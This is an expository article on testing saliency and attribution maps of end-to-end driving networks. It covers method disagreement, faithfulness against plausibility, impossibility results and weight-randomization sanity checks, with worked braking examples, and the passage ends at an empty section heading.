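# Sanity checks and ground-truth tests of saliency methods on driving networks

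## What does a saliency map of a driving network claim?

A driving network is a trained network that turns camera images, or a list of surrounding objects, into steering, braking or a planned path. An attribution method scores each part of one input by its supposed contribution to one of the network's outputs. These scores make up a saliency map, which engineers usually draw as a heatmap over the camera image. A heatmap that highlights a cyclist naturally suggests that the car slowed down because of the cyclist, but this can be wrong, and researchers have developed several ways to check. Much of the checking so far has been done on image classifiers, which name what is in a picture, and only part of it has been extended to driving networks.

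People want such maps because of how driving networks learn. In older, modular driving software, separate programs handle perception, localization, planning and control, so an engineer can trace a mistake to the program that made it. An end-to-end network replaces those programs with one learned function. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) name imitation learning as the dominant training method, in which the weights are adjusted until the outputs match what a human driver did with the same view of the road. A network can match the driver's actions without using the information the driver used. Driving data contain many accidental correlations, as Tampuu and colleagues point out, and a network can come to rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't a proper reason for the driving action. Exposing shortcuts is one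 of the better reasons to want a saliency map.

### Three kinds of driving network

NVIDIA's PilotNet began as a network that maps one image to one number. The version in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) takes an image from a single front camera. It has a fixed normalization layer, five convolutional layers (which slide small learned filters across the image) and three fully connected layers, with about 250,000 parameters in all. The output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The network uses the inverse because the radius is infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive).

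NVIDIA later replaced PilotNet's single steering angle with a trajectory. A steering angle carries no information about the course further ahead, and it does not determine a real car's path, which also depends on the car's dynamics, the road surface and the banking of the road. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the new version, whose training label consists of 100 three-dimensional points spaced a metre apart.

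Planners with several cameras make up a second family. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies three of them, UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD, each of which takes six synchronized camera images and outputs a planned path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls UniAD, the best known of the three, a conceptual turning point because it organizes detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan. UniAD's modules are transformers, networks in which each element of the input can draw on the others. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how learned queries carry information from module to module until a planner at the end outputs waypoints, the positions the car should reach at successive moments.

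PlanT does not use pixels. The original version (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) takes a list of boxes seen from above, one for each nearby vehicle and one for each segment of the route. Each box has six numbers: two for position and one each for orientation, width, length, and either the vehicle's speed or the segment's place in the route. A transformer turns the list into four future waypoints. Its successor, PlanT 2.0, outputs eight waypoints, a quarter of a second apart, and a separate path of twenty points, a metre apart. The third and fourth waypoints determine the planned speed, and the path determines the steering.

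A saliency map takes a different form for each network. For PilotNet, it is a heatmap over one image. For UniAD, it is six heatmaps, with scores that divide credit between cameras as well as within each image. For PlanT, it can be a short column of numbers, one per object. These numbers are by far the easiest to check, because an experimenter can delete a car from PlanT's input list without leaving a grey patch in an image.

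### Choosing the number to explain

Attribution methods explain one number at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents the network as a function f that takes an input x with d features and returns a single real number, the target scalar. For a classifier, the target is easy to choose. If the top class is "husky", the target is the husky score.

PilotNet's steering value, 1/r, is also a single number, but evidence for a left turn lowers it and evidence for a right turn raises it, whereas evidence for "husky" always raises the husky score. A map of absolute scores therefore doesn't show which way each part of the image steers the car. On a straight road the output is near zero, and large scores of opposite sign can cancel in the total.

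Choosing what to explain is even harder when the network outputs a path, because no single number is the decision. Eight two-dimensional waypoints contain sixteen numbers, and a PilotNet trajectory label contains three hundred. An engineer could explain the sideways position of the last waypoint, the planned speed, or the sum of all the coordinates, though the sum has no obvious physical meaning. Each choice produces a map of something the network computes, but the maps may look different.

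Yang and colleagues want to know whether attribution maps can warn of risky plans. They score image regions by how far the planned path moves from the original when part of the input is covered. Let ŷ be the path the planner produces from the full six-camera input, V the set of all image regions, and S a subset of V. They first keep only S, cover everything else with a baseline value, and obtain a new path ŷ(S). The sufficiency score is −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖₂, so its best possible value is zero. Then they cover S and keep the rest. The necessity score is ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖₂, which grows as the path moves further from the original. A search adds regions in the order that most improves a weighted sum of both scores, since either score alone could mislead. Regions with high sufficiency but low necessity may be redundant background. If necessity is high but sufficiency is low, the planner may simply react badly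 to any damage to its input.

Distance as a target discards direction, so braking early and swerving left can produce the same number. It is also useless for a plain gradient map, because at the unaltered input the distance is zero, its minimum, so the squared distance has zero gradient at every pixel. Distance therefore suits methods that alter the input, but a gradient method evaluated at the original picture needs another target, such as a single coordinate.

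*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) measures how removing an object changes PlanT 2.0's planned speed and path. For speed, it records the absolute change. For the path, it records the average displacement error, the mean distance between matching points of the old and new paths. It divides each change by its noise floor, the output change that occurs when nothing relevant has changed, and keeps the larger ratio. Both measures are needed because an object may mainly affect only one of them. In the paper's example, a slow car ahead on a road with one lane per direction may reduce the planned speed without changing the path. If the road has a second lane in the same direction, the same car may shift the path into an overtaking manoeuvre at nearly unchanged speed.

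Some planners score several candidate trajectories and select one, so anyone making a saliency map must also choose which trajectory to explain. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) attributes the selected trajectory to internal features of the network and notes that other candidates in the same scene may yield considerably different scores. A map explaining why the car took one trajectory can differ from a map explaining why it did not take another.

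### How the methods compute their scores

Fixing the target does not determine the scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that only one output constrains the d unknown scores, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Each method adds its own assumptions to arrive at one set. The definitions below come mostly from work on classifiers, but they apply to any driving network that has a target scalar f and the parts the method needs.

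- **Gradient.** The score of pixel i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the target changes when the pixel changes by a tiny amount. A pixel can matter a great deal and still score near zero if f happens to be flat around the current input.
- **Gradient times input.** The score is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. A pixel with value zero always scores zero, whatever the network does with it.
- **Integrated gradients.** This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, often a black image, to the real input: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
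- **Guided backpropagation.** The calculation resembles the gradient, but with a changed rule at each ReLU, a unit that passes positive values and blocks negative ones. On the way back from the output, the method also sets negative gradient entries to zero.
- **Grad-CAM.** Here the scores come from a late convolutional layer, usually the last. The method weights each of its feature maps Aₖ by wₖ, the gradient of the target with respect to that map averaged over all positions, and keeps the positive part: ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ). The result is coarse and needs enlarging to image size. With 1/r as the target, keeping the positive part favours evidence for steering right, so a left turn calls for a flipped sign.
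- **SmoothGrad.** This is an average of N maps, each computed on a copy of the input with random noise added: (1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ), where E is the underlying map and gₙ the noise.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation.** The method starts from the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant.
- **Occlusion.** The score of a patch is the target on the full image minus the target with that patch covered.
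- **RISE.** Instead of one patch at a time, RISE covers the image with many random masks. A pixel scores highly if the target tends to be high when the pixel is visible.
- **Shapley values.** The score of a feature is the average change in the target when that feature joins the ones already present, taken over all possible orders of joining. The exact calculation takes 2^d evaluations, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. A scene with a dozen objects is within reach; a camera image needs sampling or a division into regions.
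- **Attention scores.** A transformer builds each new element as a weighted mixture of other elements, and this method uses the weights themselves as relevance.

Planners often use attention. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight sets of attention weights in each, which have to be combined to make a saliency map. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compare three ways to do this: averaging the weights in the last layer, summing them over all layers (as PlanT's designers did), and rollout, which multiplies the layers' weights together with an allowance for connections that bypass them. They then add up each object's scores over the outputs that control the car. Two of these outputs set the speed and twenty set the path, so the sum contains ten times as many steering terms as speed terms. The weights measure how strongly information from an object flows into an output's internal representation, not whether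 the output value would change without the object.

### Faithful maps and convincing maps

A heatmap amounts to a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the network's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness and plausibility should be treated as separate properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does, which for a saliency map means how closely it matches what the output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which means how closely the map matches what a person thinks should matter.

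Suppose a network brakes with another car forty metres ahead, just before a motorway bridge that casts a dark band across the road. Lightening the band stops the braking, but deleting the car changes nothing. A saliency map that marks the car is plausible but unfaithful, and passengers would accept it. The correct map marks the shadow, but it would look broken, and an engineer who rejected it for that reason would lose the evidence of a dangerous fault.

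The bridge example is invented, but the PilotNet group had a similar problem. Bojarski and colleagues tuned their car on a demonstration course during a rainy spell in Las Vegas before a 2017 trade show. The car drove worse when the sun came out. Later the organizers changed the fencing and banners around the track, and the car failed to stay in its lane. Retraining with the new light and surroundings fixed these problems. This suggests the network had come to depend on things beside the road, though the retraining did not show which ones.

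Arguments from plausibility are common in driving research. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) computed maps for PilotNet with VisualBackProp, NVIDIA's own method, and concluded that the network learns features that "make sense" to a human. They also shifted the highlighted pixels and measured the steering, which is better evidence. Renz and colleagues report that PlanT's attention picks out objects that match intuition about safe driving. As a quantitative check, they had a rule-based driver react only to the object with the most attention and counted its collisions. Few collisions would mean the object was worth avoiding, but PlanT's own plan could still have depended on something else.

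Researchers still compare saliency maps by eye when interpreting current driving models. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the planned trajectory of a seven-camera driving model and finds that one variant shows more attribution around a vulnerable road user at the front left. The paper calls the comparison qualitative and suggests only that the difference may indicate an additional visual cue, which is about the strongest claim the images alone can support.

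Even a large panel of expert drivers could not settle whether a map is faithful, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, whose reasoning seems right. People who already understood the network well enough to judge the map would not need it. Human-made reference labels also fail, because they record what the network should use, while a map has to explain wrong decisions as well as right ones. Evidence that people perform better with the explanation doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap marks random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when the heatmap marks punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though the heatmap has nothing to do with how the classifier works.

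A network that drives well probably relies on roughly what good drivers rely on, so a plausible map is a reasonable starting guess about what the network uses. But anyone could make that guess without computing the map, and it is wrong in exactly those scenes where the network depends on something odd. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language, but their argument does not depend on the input being text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem for language models, one that researchers can assess only through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

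### Where a reference answer can come from

If people cannot say what the correct map is, an experiment has to determine at least part of it. Randomization provides the least information about the correct map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, or trains a second network on shuffled labels, and compares the resulting maps with the original network's. Nobody knows the correct map for a randomized network, so the test requires only that the map change, because the learned behaviour it was meant to explain is gone.

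Experimenters can get more ground truth by planting a cue in the training scenes, such as an orange post at the roadside whenever the label is a left turn, and checking that the trained network relies on it. A faithful map must then mark the post. However, the network has learned an artificial task, and a method that finds orange posts may do worse with subtler cues.

Removal works on an ordinary network. The experimenter deletes one object from a scene, holds the rest fixed and measures the change in the target scalar. But objects can hide each other's effect. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the case of two objects that are each enough to make the car stop. The car still stops when either one is deleted, so both appear irrelevant. To fix this, the paper adds each object alone to an empty scene, which shows that both matter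 but misses any effect that needs the two together. In camera images, covering a region also introduces something new. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether an output dropped because important evidence disappeared or because the edit disturbed the network.

### Measuring whether two maps agree

Comparing maps by eye is unreliable, so these tests need a numerical measure. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels or objects in each map by score and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the exact reverse. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Adebayo and colleagues compute it with both signed scores and absolute values. If every score keeps its size but flips its sign, so that everything that contributed to steering left now contributes to steering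 right, the correlation between the original and flipped maps is 1 with absolute values and −1 with signed scores.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps patch by patch, and equals 1 when the maps are identical. Because it is sensitive to layout, two maps that trace the same outlines can score well even when their most important pixels differ.

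Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored pixels or objects that two maps have in common. It ignores everything below the cut, as users of the map often do. For example, two maps might rank five objects identically except that one puts the lead car first and a cyclist second, while the other reverses them. Their rank correlation is 0.9 and their top-2 overlap is complete, but their top-1 overlap is zero. A user looking for the single object behind the braking would get a different answer from each map.

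## Why do different methods give different maps of the same network?

Methods can disagree even about a network small enough to write on one line. One example is the braking rule f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is the strength of a lead car's brake light, x₂ is the strength of a red signal, and f is how hard the car brakes, from 0 to 1. In the scene to explain, the brake light is fully on and a truck hides half of the signal, so x = (1, 0.5). The cues add up to 1.5, which the rule caps at 1, so the car brakes fully. The baseline is an empty road, x = (0, 0), where f = 0.

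### Four correct answers for one braking rule

The gradient is (0, 0) because the sum is already above 1, so a slightly dimmer brake light or a slightly clearer signal leaves the braking at 1. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, but it is a poor guide to why the car is braking. The same problem arises when the rule is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey work through f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The output is 0.993 higher than at the baseline, but the slope is only about 0.034, so the gradient makes the only input look almost irrelevant.

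Removing one cue at a time gives scores of (0.5, 0). Without the brake light, f(0, 0.5) = 0.5, so the braking falls by half, but without the signal, f(1, 0) = 1, so it stays the same. An engineer should compute this to find out whether the car would have braked as hard with one cue missing.

Integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3). It increases both cues proportionally from the baseline, so at a fraction α of the way their sum is 1.5α, which reaches 1 at α = 2/3. The slope for each cue is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying this average by each cue's total change, 1 and 0.5, gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The scores divide the full braking between the cues, but this division assumes that both cues increase together, which need not happen on a real road.

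Shapley values also divide up the full braking, but they are computed by switching the cues on completely, one at a time, in every possible order. If the brake light comes first, it adds 1 and the signal adds 0. If the signal comes first, it adds 0.5 and the brake light adds the other 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.75 for the brake light and 0.25 for the signal.

None of these results is a miscalculation. Even a single method gives different scores with different baselines. If integrated gradients starts from (0, 0.5), a road where the half-hidden signal is already present, the sum reaches 1 halfway along the path and the scores become (0.5, 0), the same as removal gives. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier experiments in which a zero baseline and an average-input baseline could give most features opposite signs. They consider this correct behaviour as long as the researcher states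 the baseline, which seems fair.

Methods also differ in what they put in place of a missing input. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the input space where methods agree, has a toy model in which one feature contributes twice its value. That feature's score still picks up a nonlinear part if the replacement values preserve its correlation with another feature. On the road, lit brake lights and red signals tend to appear together. To "remove" the brake light, an experimenter can switch it off and leave the signal red, or substitute whatever usually accompanies a red signal, which is probably another lit brake light. With the second kind of replacement, an input that the network ignores can be given credit just because it predicts an input that the network uses.

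### Redundant cues

Now the truck moves away and the signal is fully visible, so x = (1, 1). Removing only the brake light leaves f(0, 1) = 1, and removing only the signal leaves f(1, 0) = 1. Both cues therefore score zero, although the car would not brake if both were removed. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling* fixes this by adding each cue alone to an empty road, which gives scores of (1, 1).

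For comparison, a second car brakes only when both cues are present, following the rule max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The table gives the scores for the brake light and the signal at (1, 1), where both cars brake fully.

| Method | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Removing one cue | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Adding one cue to an empty road | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
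| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the two cars identical maps. If mud on the lens hides the signal, the first car still stops behind the braking car, but the second drives into it. The maps can't be used to predict this difference, although splitting the credit evenly is reasonable.

An engineer can tell the cars apart by reading Yang and colleagues' keep and remove scores separately. In the first car, the brake light alone has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and a necessity of 0. In the second, its sufficiency is −1 and its necessity is 1. Some of this information is lost when their search combines the scores, because each region's final score is the gain when it joins the selected set. If two cues are redundant, the one the search takes first gets the sufficiency weight as its score, and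 the other gets the necessity weight. Unless the weights are equal, a tie-break therefore gives two interchangeable cues different scores.

### How large the disagreement is

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 24 thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement. Two are Spearman rank correlation and top-k overlap. Three are stricter versions of top-k overlap, which count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The last is the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same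 order.

They applied these to six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values). None of the models was a driving network. For a small network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. On news text, two methods mostly gave the same rank to less than 10% of the top words.

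On a standard image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a top-k overlap of 0.95, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored a modest number of large image regions by hiding them, whereas the gradient methods scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suspect that this difference in size matters. A correlation over thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels can be close to zero even when two heatmaps look fairly similar, so the practical disagreement is probably smaller than 0.001 suggests.

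In the tabular results, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found a similar pattern with brain scans. Integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated at 0.96 or more in every configuration, while the plain gradient correlated with integrated gradients at −0.35 in one of them. Multiplying by the input apparently matters more than whether the gradient is taken at one point or along a path.

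Some measured disagreement between methods is noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP, on tabular data. LIME's scores for the same input varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The paper gives this as one possible reason the two methods' results differ. The others are their different definitions and LIME's use of a straight line to fit a stepped function, and the experiment can't separate the three. Anyone comparing two sampling methods should first run each one twice to see how much its own results vary.

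There is less evidence for driving planners. Yang and colleagues did not correlate maps directly, but they repeated their risk analysis using RISE maps of the same planners instead of their own. Both methods used the same image regions and covered them in the same way. On GenAD, their own maps suggested that the spread of scores within each camera view was the best warning of trajectory error (a rank correlation of 0.298), while unequal scores between cameras were nearly uninformative (0.048). With RISE, the correlations were 0.169 and 0.246, so unequal scores between cameras became the better warning. The combined risk signal was weaker with RISE but still present, though an engineer would have reached a different conclusion about what kind of reliance is dangerous.

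### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines two popular mathematical requirements that one might hope would identify a trustworthy method. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both requirements.

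The theorem has two more premises. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of interest, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

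Suppose a user has to decide, from the attribution scores alone, between any two behaviours within the range, such as braking that rises as the lead car gets closer and braking that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the user's guaranteed success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is the total that coin-flipping achieves.

A method that satisfies completeness can give the same score to two networks that respond in opposite ways when the lead car comes closer. Suppose the only feature is the lead car's closeness c, which is currently 0.6 and has a baseline of 0. Network A brakes with strength c. Network B's braking rises to 0.8 at c = 0.4 and then falls, passing through 0.6 at c = 0.6. Neither brakes at c = 0. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in braking f from the baseline, so the single feature must score f(0.6) − f(0) = 0.6 for both networks.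 But if the lead car comes closer, A brakes harder and B brakes less. If the method is also linear, the same argument applies to one feature among many.

This is a worst-case result, and nobody deliberately trains network B, so real networks might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets, five tabular and three of small images, and used attribution scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost every case. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image networks classified digits, clothes and small photographs, so the numbers don't transfer to a steering network, although the theorem's premises fit a ReLU steering network about as well as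 they fit a classifier.

The theorem doesn't cover several cases. If the model is linear, most methods recover it correctly. For small enough changes, the gradient is reliable and does better than integrated gradients and SHAP. The theorem also doesn't cover deleting an object outright, since the deleted state is the baseline itself. A complete method can still mislead in that case. In the two-cue example, integrated gradients gave the half-hidden signal 1/3, but deleting it changed nothing. The theorem is about what a score can reveal, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as making disagreement between methods unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different problem, the ranking of correlated features.

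Bilodeau and colleagues also leave open the most obvious approach, changing the input repeatedly and observing the output. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, then n random queries within a distance δ detect a sensitivity of size ε with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, with no false positives. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries of a single feature give about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels, which is a good reason to test whole objects instead.

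### Pixels against objects on driving networks

Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2023) at Nagoya University compared methods on networks that process road scenes in *More Persuasive Explanation Method for End-to-End Driving Models*. They built a dataset of 500 two-frame clips, labelled each for whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right, and trained three networks to predict those labels. LRCN-18 and LRCN-50 pass image features through a recurrent network, while 3D-CNN applies filters across both frames at once. All three are closer to classifiers than to planners because they output which actions are available, not a steering angle or a path.

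The object-level method covers one object's bounding box with grey and scores the object by the absolute change in the prediction. In the 2023 study, eight licensed drivers found the resulting maps more persuasive than Grad-CAM heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues defined persuasiveness as how well a map matches human judgement about what matters, which is plausibility. They concede in follow-up work that a persuasive map need not be faithful.

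A year later, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues added a faithfulness test and two more pixel methods in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*. They masked the highest-scored parts of the image, from 1% to 60% of its area, and measured how well the predicted actions still matched the original ones. When this match is plotted against the percentage masked, a smaller area under the curve means that the masked parts mattered more. Five licensed drivers also rated the maps from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the area under the curve, then the rating.

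| Method | LRCN-18 | LRCN-50 | 3D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object masking | 30.94 / 4.20 | 40.01 / 3.52 | 33.41 / 3.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.01 / 3.31 | 42.18 / 2.74 | 38.97 / 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 / 3.25 | 47.30 / 2.91 | 38.64 / 3.20 |
| Gradient | 44.27 / 3.43 | 46.37 / 2.99 | 39.37 / 3.24 |

Object masking scores best in every comparison, but the masking test favours it. The method ranks objects by how much the prediction changes when each is masked, and the test masks the top-ranked objects and measures the same effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and note that masking a larger box tends to change the prediction more. Large boxes usually belong to nearby vehicles, which people consider important, so box size could raise both the test score and the agreement with human judgments even if the network gave vehicles no special weight.

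As a check on box size, the 2023 study included simpler models trained on lists of objects and explained with LIME. Drivers found those maps slightly more persuasive still. But these were different models with lower accuracy, and the drivers could again judge only how persuasive the maps were.

The pixel methods make a fairer comparison, since none of them works by masking. Among these methods, the drivers' ratings didn't match the results of the faithfulness test. Drivers rated the plain gradient highest of the three on every network, yet it had the worst area on two networks. On LRCN-50, integrated gradients had the best area of the three and the lowest rating. With five raters and gaps as small as 0.03 points, the order of the ratings is uncertain, but there is no sign that drivers could tell by looking which pixel map was more faithful. The order of the methods also depends on the network.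 Grad-CAM does better than the gradient on LRCN-18 but worse on LRCN-50.

A second task showed participants only the parts of the image that a map ranked highest and asked which actions were available. Their answers matched their full-image answers slightly better with object-level maps (74.6% to 75.7%) than with the best pixel method (73.5% to 73.9%). This measures whether a map shows enough of the scene for a person to drive, but the network may be using something else.

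### Averaging the maps or choosing by the question

Averaging saliency maps makes sense for repeated runs of one noisy method, because every run estimates the same quantity. The four methods here estimate different quantities, so averaging them treats a difference in definition as measurement error. For the braking scene at (1, 0.5), the mean of the four answers is about (0.48, 0.15). These scores don't give the effect of a small change or of a missing cue, and they don't add up to the braking. The mean also depends on which methods are included. Adding gradient times input, which also gives (0, 0), lowers both scores by a fifth without adding any information.

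The alternative is to decide on the question first. "Would the car still have braked without the cyclist?" calls for removing the cyclist. "Would it brake harder if the cyclist were slightly closer?" calls for a small change in position, or a gradient. "How should we divide the braking among everything in view, relative to an empty road?" calls for Shapley values, which should be reported with their baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the task concretely, then looking for a method that addresses it directly. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That goes a little too far for safety work, because once an engineer has asked whether the car would have braked without the cyclist, (0.5, 0) and (0.75, 0.25) can't both be right.

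Choosing a method by the question it answers is clearly better than averaging the maps, but someone who computes six maps and then picks the question to suit the nicest one has learned nothing. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Of the 14 participants who met such conflicts in their own work, only 14% proposed measuring fidelity. Settling a disagreement by intuition only tests which map is more plausible.

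### When the methods agree

*XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as stronger evidence that a result is not an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that the explanation is right. The brain-scan study interprets its own correlations of 0.96 more cautiously, as consistency between two related summaries that does not establish fidelity.

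Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that they are right when their errors have a common cause. Suppose two methods each mark the wrong object in 20% of scenes. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of scenes and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are wrong at most about 6% of the time. If a shared flaw causes all the errors, the methods agree in every scene and are still wrong in 20% of them, so their agreement adds no evidence. *XALIGN* compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. The first two both compute or approximate Shapley values, so matching maps from all three are weaker evidence than matching maps from three independent methods.

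Flaws shared by several methods are easy to find in driving scenes. The network described earlier brakes for the shadow under a motorway bridge, but if the shadow's pixels are completely black, with a value of zero, three methods wrongly score it as irrelevant. Gradient times input gives every black pixel zero. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the shadow zero because its pixels already equal the baseline. Occlusion with a black patch also gives zero because the patch changes nothing. For the redundant cues at (1, 1), the gradient, gradient times input and one-at-a-time removal all wrongly give (0, 0). The problem is broader in the counterexamples in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof, where every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same score.

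*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a network's training objective, so that developers can directly increase or reduce disagreement. This training might make the network simpler, and the maps could then be more accurate, since methods tend to coincide on linear models. But it might only align the outputs of two methods that fail in the same way, and the agreement score is the same in both cases.

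Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they fail in different ways. Removal misses redundant causes, and addition to an empty road misses causes that only work together. If both methods score the lead car highly, neither problem has hidden its effect. Disagreement is also informative. In the two-cue cars, (0, 0) from removal with (1, 1) from addition means that either cue is enough, and the reverse means that the car needs both.

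## Does the map change when the network's weights or training labels are randomized?

Several attribution methods can produce the same map and still be wrong if they share a flaw, such as tracing the outlines in the image regardless of how the network uses them. The weight and label randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues can expose this flaw. Nearly all published results from these tests are for image classifiers and object detectors, and nobody appears to have published both tests on a driving network.

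### Randomizing the weights

The parameter randomization test starts with a trained network and one image. The experimenter computes the map, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. In the cascading version, the experimenter then randomizes the layer below too, and so on down to the first layer, until no learned weights remain. A second version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, to show which layers the map depends on.

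Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, in 17 blocks. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. They compared maps using four measures: rank correlation of the signed scores, rank correlation of their absolute values, structural similarity (SSIM), and correlation of the edge directions in the two maps. All four are close to zero when one map is random noise.

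Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the randomization moved down the network, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because, in every network, its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, unsurprisingly, since it multiplies the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map. Both methods also failed when only a single layer was randomized.

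The paper sets no numerical threshold for passing, and the result can depend on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps were among the least changed as measured by SSIM, along with those from the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's maps are so smooth that SSIM may miss a shift in their peaks, so the method's pass is based on the other comparisons.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network with a continuous output, as a steering network has. This Inception v4 network estimates a child's age in months from a bone X-ray. After they randomized all of its weights, its guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from the originals, so a doctor looking at them could miss that the network no longer had its trained weights.

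How quickly the map changes can also be informative. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies the cascading test to a crop-disease classifier, using 40 images of apple leaves. Randomizing only the final classifier lowered Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the original map to 0.39. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.75 after that step and 0.81 after the next, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were also randomized. The paper concludes that image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad had looked sensitive to randomization in the original study, so a method that passes the test on one network may not pass it on another.

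### How a random network can highlight a lane line

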